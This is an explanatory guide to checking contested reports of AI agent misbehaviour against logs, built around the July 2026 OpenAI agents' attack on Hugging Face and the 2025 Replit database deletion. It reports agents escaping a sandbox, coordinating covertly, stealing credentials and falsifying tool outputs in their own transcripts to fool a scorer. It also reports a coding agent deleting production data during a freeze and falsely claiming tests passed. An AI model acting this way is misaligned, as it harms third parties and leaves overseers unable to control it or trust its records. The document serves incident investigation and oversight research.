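# How to check contested reports of AI agent misbehaviour against the logs

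## The July 2026 dispute and the kinds of claim an incident report makes

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by running commands or using other tools over many steps. After someone gives it an instruction, the model writes a command, a surrounding program called the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. A run can last minutes or days. Agents sometimes do things that the people who launched them did not intend, such as deleting a database or breaking into another company's servers. Anyone investigating what happened has to rely mostly on logs, which here means any machine record of events, including server entries, network traffic and messages between agents.

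The most important log is usually the transcript, the record of one agent's run. It contains the agent's instructions, its tool calls (the commands it issued), their outputs and, if the operator kept it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model generates before it acts or answers. Investigators and journalists like to quote chains of thought because they read a little like a diary. But a chain of thought is still model output, and how closely it matches the process that produced an action is an open question.

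Much of the published evidence on misbehaving agents comes from tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to measure and compare models, and a scorer is the program or model that decides whether an agent has passed a task. Developers run the riskier benchmarks in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated so that nothing inside it can reach other systems.

Nobody can read all the logs of a large incident. The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The public gets an account that depends on which records survived, how its writers counted them, which lines they quoted and what they inferred.

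### What happened in July 2026

There are three first-hand accounts of the attack. The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared first, on 16 July. OpenAI, the developer whose agents carried out the attack, published a technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published theirs the same day, after two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher had worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all. The three accounts agree, or at least do not conflict, on the outline that follows.

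In early July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw, which the agent must exploit to get a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its products, because it wanted to see their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package store that fetched packages from outside. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

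On 8 July some agents began leaving one another messages in Artifactory by creating folders with the messages as their names. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them ended up on the main message board. Agents also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the open internet. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and it posted them to the board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's server to reveal some of its own files. That afternoon another agent got the server to run commands, and by the next day agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's computing clusters. METR estimated that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out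 the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI followed up an alert on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the attack on 20 July and announced the link the next day. The agents had reached internal datasets and credentials and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

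Agreement among these three accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because METR took some of the technical detail of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. The break-in itself is the best-supported part, since Hugging Face had reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events before it knew that OpenAI was involved. The accounts differ on what the agents were after. A passage from Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes an attempt to cheat the evaluation by an agent that had inferred that the site might host reference solutions. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

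### Two readings of the same reports

Reporters adopted the word "rogue" within days. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, collected some of the early coverage, which included the phrase "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" in the Wall Street Journal and a Terminator joke from the Associated Press.

Some careful readers think the alarm was justified. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in an essay under her own name that the incident was a major warning shot, and far more severe than earlier publicly known incidents of misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) that the report showed "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He was impressed that nobody had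 set these agents up as a team. They were separate runs that dropped their separate tasks, worked out a hierarchy and message conventions, and attacked a company together. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network described "a whole emergent AI society".

This reading is based on findings from METR. One agent sent out hundreds of work assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, in order to get results useful to the others. A sizeable minority were interested in doctoring their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, fairly obvious tests of a way to do so.

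*On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, comes close to defining "gone rogue" when it says the agents had done so in that they got into another company's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. It also notes that the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers. This meaning of "rogue" is much narrower than what most people picture when they hear the word.

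The other camp thinks the word itself does the damage. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, points to things OpenAI did. It switched off the safety mechanisms, it set tasks that had no answer, and it left a way out through Artifactory. "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash,'" as he puts it. Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees lapses in ordinary engineering. Agents should never have been able to alter the record of their own actions, he argues, and routine monitoring of network traffic in and out of the sandboxes should have caught the activity early. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran an analysis on 11 September that put the breach down to human decisions, and Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, cites it in a broader complaint about commentators who accept the industry's own stories of how powerful its products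 are. (The Bulletin's piece also travelled in cruder form. In Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a conservative site's summary, engineers watch the model exploit the flaw and let it carry on to see what it could do.)

This reflects a worry that companies will shift the blame onto their models. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, summarised the excuse for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." By November the incident had drawn inquiries from a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warned in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for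 it.

The best evidence for this camp's view comes from OpenAI's own chronology. In May, agents were leaving notes for each other in Artifactory. On 26 May an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and closed the holes they knew of, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, which seems fair. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier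 response.

The two readings conflict less than their tone suggests. Anyone who calls the incident a containment failure has already accepted that the agents did something that called for containment. thezvi also criticised OpenAI, saying he was disappointed by how little self-reflection he found in its report, especially on decision making and safety culture. OpenAI itself takes both views. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, and the company's technical report devotes a long section to security controls that OpenAI had to strengthen. Saxe, an expert whom Scientific American interviewed, also held both views. He expected people to look back on the incident as an inflection point in AI safety, and he thought that better planning could have limited the breach, though he admitted that he did not know the details of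 OpenAI's set-up.

Even the sharpest-looking disagreement, over whether there were 1,200 agents or "one model, run 1,200 times", is mostly about which fact to put first. Salvaggio's phrase is close to the truth, since about 95% of the agents ran on a single model. This makes it less surprising that many of them had the same idea, and METR makes a similar point about how readily agents understood each other's cryptic messages. But the runs were separate and had separate tasks, and the agents used messages to pass files, credentials and assignments from one run to another, which is coordination even between copies of the same model.

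The dispute comes partly from the scope of METR's investigation. OpenAI and METR had agreed that METR would study the agents' behaviour but not the safeguards, a limit Higgins objects to. Someone who reads only METR's findings will therefore think the incident was mainly about the agents, while someone who starts from OpenAI's list of early warnings will focus on the engineers and managers. People who have read both still disagree about whether similar agents would behave this way in a better-run test, how far the case should change expectations about later systems, and who should be held responsible. Logs are directly relevant to the first question and partly relevant to the second, but they cannot settle the third.

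### Seven levels of claim

Most participants agree on the sequence of events but disagree about which claims those events support. It helps to sort the claims by level.

| Level of claim | Example from July 2026 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unauthorised code ran on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July | Time-stamped records from the affected system, preferably with a second source |
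| Action | An OpenAI agent sent the dataset that ran the code | A tool call in a transcript that matches the server's record |
| Broken rule | The agent went beyond the limits of its task | The exact instructions and permissions in force for that agent at that time |
| Knowledge | The agent had recognised that the attack was out of bounds | Text from before the act in which the information appears and the model uses it |
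| Motive | The agent attacked in order to learn about the scorer | Reasons in the transcript, plus conduct that fits this purpose better than its rivals |
| Disposition | Models like this one tend to break out when a task is blocked | Rates over many runs in varied settings, including the runs in which nothing happened |
| Significance | The incident is a warning about loss of control over AI | Comparisons, trends and forecasts from outside the logs |

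Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next, because each level adds something that the earlier evidence leaves open. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face claimed about as much as its evidence supported. It knew what events had occurred and could tell from the pattern of activity that software agents had produced them, but it wrote that it did not know which model was behind them. It considered a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one, and the model turned out to be neither. The attribution came four days later, from a different kind of evidence. Among files that its agents had left with an outside storage service, OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked, and Hugging Face had OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own records of the intrusion. Claims about events also have limits. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging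 Face Incident in Plain English* that "No unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that no one had write access.

To show that an action broke a rule, an investigator needs the exact wording of the rule the agent was given. This is fairly easy for the attack itself, because METR found that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. It is harder for the message board. OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated, yet the agents that built the first board in May used shared credentials that OpenAI had given them and exploited no vulnerability. The board was "unauthorised" in the sense that it went against what OpenAI intended, but a reader has to check the instructions to see whether the agents were told to stay isolated.

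Another kind of claim concerns what an agent knew, and public statements about this tend to go further than the evidence. At the end of July Fortune (2026) reported that "the AI didn't know it was hacking". A month later METR published a line from one agent's chain of thought, which Salvaggio also quotes: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that it should continue. For that agent, at least, the Fortune claim looks wrong. But one line does not prove what 700 agents had recognised, and the presence of a rule in an agent's instructions does not prove that the rule affected a decision made days later. An agent's beliefs may also be false. Many of the agents assumed, from the published paper on ExploitGym, that a scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had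 obtained the flag, but OpenAI ran no such check. According to METR, within hours the agents had found a way to work out the flags and could have submitted them, but they spent the following days trying to fool a transcript reader that did not exist.

An agent that recognises a limit and still crosses it may be trying to get a passing score, treating another agent's request as an instruction, or repeating behaviour that was rewarded in training. The action looks the same in each case, which is why Hugging Face and METR could describe the same attack but disagree about its purpose.

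Evidence of a motive in one run, however strong, does not establish a disposition. The agents in July worked with reduced safeguards, and many had very large time budgets and tasks they could not complete. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses in its products. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has the most to gain from it, but it is the right type of evidence because the test varies the setting. More quotations from the July transcripts would not do that. METR's agreed scope excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

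A reader can't judge an incident's significance from the logs alone. Cotra's essay argues that within about six months, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment of themselves inside an AI company. That forecast depends on the July findings, but also on a view about how fast capabilities are growing and a view about how well companies will monitor their own systems. Someone can accept all of METR's findings and still reject either view.

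A claim at one level can be supported without first settling every level below it. A team can measure a disposition by counting outcomes over thousands of runs without settling a motive, and a security engineer can draw a large lesson from the event alone. An objection at one level also does not refute claims at the others. Even if Salvaggio is right that talk of "mind" misdescribes these systems, the credentials were still stolen and an agent still sent the command.

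### A small case: the Replit database

The July 2025 incident at Replit, a company that sells an AI coding agent, is easier to analyse because it involved one user and one agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for people who run software businesses, was building an application with the agent and posting about it on X. He reported that he had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission, and that the agent had then deleted the project's production database, which he said held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

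Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable. He said that Replit had backups and could restore a project with one click. He also said that it was starting to separate development and production databases automatically, and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risk to their code. He added that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and that Replit would now make it search that documentation.

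So the event and the action are about as secure as such things get, because the injured user and the responsible company agree on them. The broken rule is well supported too. Lemkin described the freeze, and Masad acknowledged the complaint. (Masad's promise of a planning mode also suggests that the freeze existed only as words in a conversation, with no control in the software to enforce it.)

It is harder to establish whether the agent knew it was violating the freeze instruction. When Lemkin pressed it for an explanation, the agent said it had seen the instruction, panicked and made a catastrophic error of judgement. News stories quoted this widely. But the agent wrote it after the fact, in reply to an angry customer asking what it had done wrong, and language models readily produce fluent apologies under those conditions, whatever led to the command. The transcript up to the deletion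 would be better evidence if it showed that the freeze instruction was still in the text the model was working from and that the model referred to it in the steps just before. "Panicked" is a claim about motive, and the only support for it in the public posts is the agent's own later statement.

According to headlines, the agent lied about recovery. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker has information that it is false and makes it to get the listener to believe it. The agent's statement about the rollback was false, as Lemkin showed when he tried the rollback and it worked. But the record contains no evidence that the agent had information that the statement was false, and Masad's remark about missing documentation suggests that the agent gave a confident answer about a feature on which it had no correct information. Masad had an interest in that explanation, but language models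 very often go wrong in this way. When Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, he wrote that the agent had been wrong. He spoke of lying in connection with other things, including a claim that software tests had passed when they had not.

The claim about the tests needs a separate check, which could give a different result. If the agent ran the tests, its transcript would show the failures as tool output a few lines above the statement that everything had passed, which would be evidence that the agent knew the statement was false. If it never ran them, the statement was a fabrication, which is bad in a different way. For the rollback, the equivalent evidence would be a step where the agent read about the restore feature or listed the available backups before telling Lemkin there were none. Without such a step, the logs support only the claim that the agent made a false statement about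 recovery.

This one project does not show how often Replit's agent behaved this way for other users. The company was still right to change its product. Whether or not the agent ever lied, its ability to delete production data during a freeze was reason enough to separate the databases.

### Explanations to hold open

An investigator who settles on one explanation early will find plenty of log entries that fit it, so it helps to write down the competing explanations first, along with the evidence that would distinguish them.

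The simplest of these explanations is that someone permitted the act, or gave instructions loose enough to cover it. OpenAI's first statement, as Straight Arrow reported it, acknowledged that the test prompted models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". That could be read as permission, but METR found that the tasks limited agents to one specified flaw. Higgins says the agents coordinated as instructed. The record contradicts this, at least for OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, but these agents had separate tasks and used a channel that nobody had provided for the purpose. However, once an agent was on the board, it received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR allows that it may have taken them as instructions. Testing this explanation requires reading the whole prompt and everything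 the agent later received that was phrased as an order.

The task may also have had no honest solution. METR cites an ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended flaw. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. A task that no model has solved is not necessarily impossible, though writers on both sides conflate the two. The high proportion of unsolved tasks on the board makes blocked tasks a large part of any explanation, but the response to a blocked task is not inevitable, since an agent can also report that it is stuck.

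Trained habits are a different kind of rival explanation, because they explain where a behaviour came from without excusing it. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases where it had rewarded this kind of conduct. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp through an interface that could not set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, gave itself control of the machine, changed the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that fed into the model. Only a developer can check such a history, so outsiders have to trust the developer's account or ask for the training records.

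Another explanation is that a person may have been directing the agent. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have ruled out a criminal with a well-built tool, which would be the sensible first guess in most intrusions. To rule it out, an investigator has to trace the instructions back to their source. METR traced the hunt for Hugging Face credentials to a message from the agent that had founded the board, after that agent had come across a dataset it could not open. Salvaggio accepts that nobody sat at a computer and ordered the attack, so few people now defend this explanation in the July case. It remains possible in any case where the only evidence comes from the victim's side.

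Simple mistakes explain more of the behaviour in these incidents than dramatic retellings suggest. Examples probably include the Replit agent's answer about rollbacks, the belief in a transcript-reading scorer that did not exist, and one leading agent's idea that Hugging Face's machines might be serving the ExploitGym targets. METR could find no clear basis for that idea. When an agent acts purposefully on a mistake, its behaviour can look baffling or sinister to anyone who does not know about the mistake.

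The analyst may also have misread the messages. The agents wrote to each other in long strings of capitals and abbreviations that are hard to understand without a lot of context. METR's investigators at first thought PHASEONE, a term that appeared often in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' large projects. They did not learn until their third visit to OpenAI that it was usually the name of an agent.

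## Checking the record: what was kept, what is missing and who acted

An investigator has to test these explanations against records that somebody else selected and copied. In the July case, OpenAI supplied most of the records. METR and Redwood could not search the company's systems themselves, so they asked for datasets and then had to work out what was missing from them. OpenAI invited them back twice because of the gaps they found, and their findings changed each time.

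### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the message board. Before they left two days later, OpenAI had added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. On their second visit, in early August, OpenAI explained how it had picked the transcripts, which by then numbered about 285. Its staff had searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or internal systems, or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

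In mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule. They came from ExploitGym runs by the research model or GPT-5.6 Sol between 7 and 13 July, and all contained the address of the main message board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

| Dataset | Selection rule | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion set (about 285 transcripts) | Text that points to the break-in | The steps of the attack, with the reasoning of agents that took them | Agents that read the same messages and stayed out; the other side of many conversations |
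| Board set (1,196 transcripts) | Text that contains the board's address | Agents that came across the board, whether or not they attacked anyone | Agents that never found the board, or that communicated only elsewhere; anything outside 7–13 July |
| Board copy (1.2 million entries) | Entry names that start with a prefix the agents used for messages | What agents posted, in order | The reasoning behind a post; messages without the prefix; other channels |

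METR used the board set to measure what share of agents joined the attack when they had the chance. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The intrusion set cannot be used to measure this because it includes only transcripts that showed signs of the attack.

That rate applies only to agents that had already found the board, and METR says these were usually agents with impossible tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them appear in none of the three datasets. If an agent got stuck, reported it and stopped without accessing the board, METR had no transcript of it. We therefore can't use the data to estimate how often a blocked agent behaves well.

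Outsiders can see exactly what a plain text search does, which is still a big advantage over a hunt for relevant material. But the search also misses things. If the two sets together hold about 1,300 transcripts and the board set holds 1,196, then roughly 100 transcripts in the intrusion set did not match the search for the board. Some of those agents may have worked on the break-in without using the main board, or their runs may have fallen outside the search dates.

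For the board copy, METR also looked at what the rule had excluded. The full store held about 20 million files and directories, of which 18.8 million lacked the prefix. With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR examined a sample of these and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, though over 90% of the sampled entries seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks. An AI model picked the sample, so this check is weaker than one based on a random sample, but many investigations never examine the excluded material at all.

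### What share of the activity the transcripts cover

To find out how much was missing, METR checked the transcripts against the board, which listed messages regardless of which transcripts OpenAI had handed over. The investigators could draw messages from the board at random and look for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If they found few of those transcripts, the set they had been given was incomplete.

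They first did this in early August, with the intrusion set. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched for the same 15 more thoroughly and matched six. It then started again with 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, the transcripts OpenAI had chosen for signs of the break-in were estimated to hold roughly 30% of the agents' activity in it.

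METR had warned in its draft that it might be missing important events. Only from the larger set did the team learn that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier AI-run search for deception had missed this.

Once they had all 1,300 transcripts, the investigators drew another 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. This time they found the exact action that had posted the message in 93 cases. For nearly all the others, they could identify the author but not the action. Three of these messages were posted after the agent's transcript broke off, and two came from a stretch that a container reset had erased. A container is the sealed-off workspace where an agent runs its commands, and the reset returned both the workspace and the agent's memory to an earlier state. Both messages from that stretch belonged to the same agent, which mentioned in its chain of thought that it had found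 posts of its own that it did not remember sending. Only one message had no identifiable author. The published figures contain a small error. METR gives six messages with a known author but no located action in its text, but seven in its table, which adds up to 101.

From this trace, METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it, because many had pieces missing. Both figures are uncertain because the sample was only 100. By the usual calculation, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%, and 99 out of 100 with anything above roughly 95%, so "well over 95%" is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone can support. METR separately estimated from the timing of resets that they had led to the loss of about 3 to 4% of the agents' activity,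 which also suggests that the transcripts are incomplete.

The missing tenth is not a random sample, because transcripts that break off early lack their endings, where agents submit their answers. METR suspects that its searches therefore found less about submissions than they should have, so the dataset is weakest on which cheats agents finally tried.

The 90% also refers to only one message board. Agents left messages in other parts of Artifactory, passed files through an outside service and shared material through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory, a figure METR found plausible but did not check closely. There is no percentage for communication outside Artifactory, only METR's impression that it was a small minority.

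### Whether anyone could have altered the records

On 6 July, after agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software, which erased every message on the earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI attested that nothing critical was missing from the period between 26 June and 6 July, but outsiders cannot verify this. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes agents breaking into OpenAI's testing infrastructure weeks before the attack. Those events fall almost entirely outside the data that METR reviewed. OpenAI had good reason to replace a compromised system quickly, but it could have kept a copy of the old one.

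The agents whose conduct the later board documents may have been able to edit or delete its entries for up to a week before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by 13 July, and OpenAI says that by 19 July they also had administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran it. METR found agents in its transcripts that tried to delete or change messages, though none that succeeded. It also saw little reason for them to alter the board. But it had no transcripts from 14 to 19 July, when deletion would have been easiest. It concluded that alteration was unlikely but did not rule it out.

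In at least 96 transcripts, the 7% with tests of tampering, an agent falsified the record of a tool call, so the transcript shows a command or result that does not match what happened. The real number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about. In one test, a command that should have printed a certain word appears to have printed a different word that the agent had planted.

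Even a small test like this changes what investigators can conclude from a transcript. They normally trust tool output most, because it comes from the machine, and are more suspicious of the model's own commentary. But in an affected transcript, the agent may have written the tool output too. METR looked for agents planning to doctor their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it, so the chain of thought seems not to have been tampered with.

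According to METR, agents had to prepare the falsification with actions that remain visible in the transcript, and they could not use it to receive output that the transcript lacked. An investigator who finds the preparation can therefore treat earlier tool output as usual, but should check anything later against another log before relying on it. This is easy for the break-in because Hugging Face has its own records. A claim that depends on a single tool result late in one agent's run is much weaker.

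The other 93% of transcripts are not necessarily clean. METR concedes that fully successful tampering might leave no sign, but argues that the gap between the crude tests it saw and tampering that erases its own traces is wide, and that it would have expected to find cases in between. This argument is reasonable for a skill that agents developed in stages and shared on a board. But at least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the method that spread had appeared on the board, and they apparently did not post easy-to-use versions of their work. The board is therefore an incomplete guide to what individual agents could do.

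Many agents wanted to rewrite their transcripts. The log files they could reach were not the ones METR later read, so editing those files achieved nothing. Some hoped to trigger a container reset, which would have wiped recent activity from the real transcript. METR saw no sign that any agent succeeded, though a successful reset might have erased the evidence.

A company could also alter its logs before sharing them. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. An outsider can do little more to check when the company under investigation supplies the logs weeks later. A developer could make the check much stronger by sending each log, as the system writes it, to storage that no agent can reach, and by giving an outside party the log's hash, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file.

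### Whether the times are right

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. METR needed them to determine which agent did something first and how fast an idea spread, so it constructed its own timeline.

The method took its fixed points from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date or a web server had sent a dated reply. METR spread the entries between two fixed points evenly. If there are n steps between times t₀ and t₁, step k gets the time t₀ + (k/n)(t₁ − t₀). Suppose an agent sees the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:20, forty steps later. The tenth step gets the time 10:05. But if one of the first few steps was a software build that took fifteen minutes, the tenth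 step really happened at about 10:16.

METR tested this by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, though the worst was about nine hours off. METR notes that these results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, and a hidden time in a cluster is easy to guess.

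The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were right to within seconds for the ten that were fixed points, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between fixed points. This is the better test because the answers came from outside the method, but ten estimates are too few to rule out a rare fault. If one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a check of ten would still miss the problem about a third of the time. METR expects some times to be off by hours, mainly near the start or end of a run and in stretches where the agent rarely saw a clock.

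The reconstructed times are accurate enough to place events on the right day and mostly at the right hour, but they are less reliable for establishing which agent acted first. METR's search found one falsified tool call that seemed to predate the message board itself, which the team attributed to a wrong time, a transcript out of order or a false alarm. METR also says that bad timestamps might explain why three agents appear to have falsified tool calls before the technique was posted on the board. A passage in which the later agent reads the earlier one's message would be better evidence that one agent copied another.

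### Records that did not come from OpenAI

Hugging Face published its own technical timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), two days before METR's work began. The company compiled it with the help of GLM 5.2, an openly available AI model. According to a passage Schneier quotes, the timeline covers about 17,600 attacker actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on a rented code sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base, so OpenAI had not selected the material.

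Fortune reported that, by Hugging Face's account, most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the figure counts attempts. Many of them also did not involve Hugging Face's servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, two days before the break-in, and attributes them to the sandbox escape and the set-up of remote control. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that responders also had to work through log events polluted with agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malware.

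Still, the two reconstructions agree where they overlap. The daily figures peak on 11 July with 7,677 actions, about 44% of the total, and METR's count of board messages peaks on the same day. METR's transcripts also show agents finding on 13 July that their Hugging Face credentials no longer worked, and Hugging Face says it locked them out that day. This agreement gives the reconstructions some support because METR got these points from its own data, which it did not do for some of the technical steps of the intrusion.

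Hugging Face's record could not show how many agents there were, because hundreds of runs that share one base and one set of stolen credentials look much like a single busy intruder to the victim. The company wrote about "the agent", while METR counted about 700.

Other outsiders found material that the agents had left in public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* comes from a threat-intelligence team that detected two public repositories where agents stored tools and stolen files. The team catalogued 544 objects, uploaded between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 UTC on 12 July. METR puts the unexplained mass stop of agents at around 01:30 that night. The last upload was within a few minutes of that, which is a useful check on METR's timeline because the upload times come from a different system with its own clock. But the uploads cover only a small part of the campaign, and they could have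 ended for some other reason.

Boyd Kane, an AI researcher with no particular background in security, had a coding agent search for leftovers of the attack. The agent found a public archive of settings files from Hugging Face datasets. One file, with an upload time of 11:30 UTC on 11 July, contains three names that also appear in Hugging Face's timeline. The names are unusual and the archive was kept for another purpose, so the match is good evidence that the file belongs to the incident. The archive was offline by 9 August. Anyone who finds such public evidence should save a copy and note where and when they got it before publishing, because the companies have a legitimate interest in removing it.

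The largest outside record came from a search by engineers at Parse, a start-up that turns websites into data for software developers. They thought the agents might have used their platform. The agents had not, but the search turned up nearly a million shortened web links that agents had created between 9 and 13 July, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. The links contained fragments of what the agents were sending. Parse and researchers from Palisade Research and other groups published their analysis on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, with a viewer for the evidence and a redacted dataset that anyone can download.

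The links are the one large body of evidence on the incident that a sceptic can examine without permission from OpenAI or Hugging Face. They also record conduct that is absent from METR's main findings, including attempts to search Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and to get other AI models to help. But a link shows only that an agent tried something, and as DT Next points out, it is not clear that these attempts worked. The links also lack the agents' private reasoning and cover only what went through public link services. The figure of 700 participating agents in the report's opening line looks like METR's, which METR had published a month earlier, so it should not count as a second source.

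The claim that all the links came from OpenAI's agents is also an inference. OpenAI told reporters that it had not yet had a chance to review the report, but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. That is weaker than a confirmation, though OpenAI had little to gain by accepting a million more traces as its own.

None of these outside records can confirm that 1,200 agents used the board, that 7% of transcripts contain falsified entries, or what any agent was thinking. The evidence for those claims is still data that OpenAI supplied.

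### Whether the actor was the agent named

A name on a message board proves little about who posted, because any agent in the July incident could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent announced that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. METR counted 19 agents with published keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day, out of some 63,000 messages. Valid signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which run or model that was. METR was at first unsure whether each name stood for one agent. It became more confident once it could trace almost any message to its author's transcript and found that names were usually consistent.

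The evidence linking the attack to OpenAI is stronger, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of it. According to a chronology on software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's first disclosure.

It is harder to check which model was responsible. OpenAI names the research model as the main driver, and METR's estimate that it made up 95% of the agents in the attack relies on transcripts that OpenAI had labelled. METR could not question the model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The research model accounts for 90% of the board set (1,074 of 1,196 transcripts), which does not contradict the 95% because it counts transcripts rather than agents. METR cannot exclude a small contribution from other models, but its message trace limits how large that could be on the main board, since nearly every sampled message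 led back to a transcript from one of the two models.

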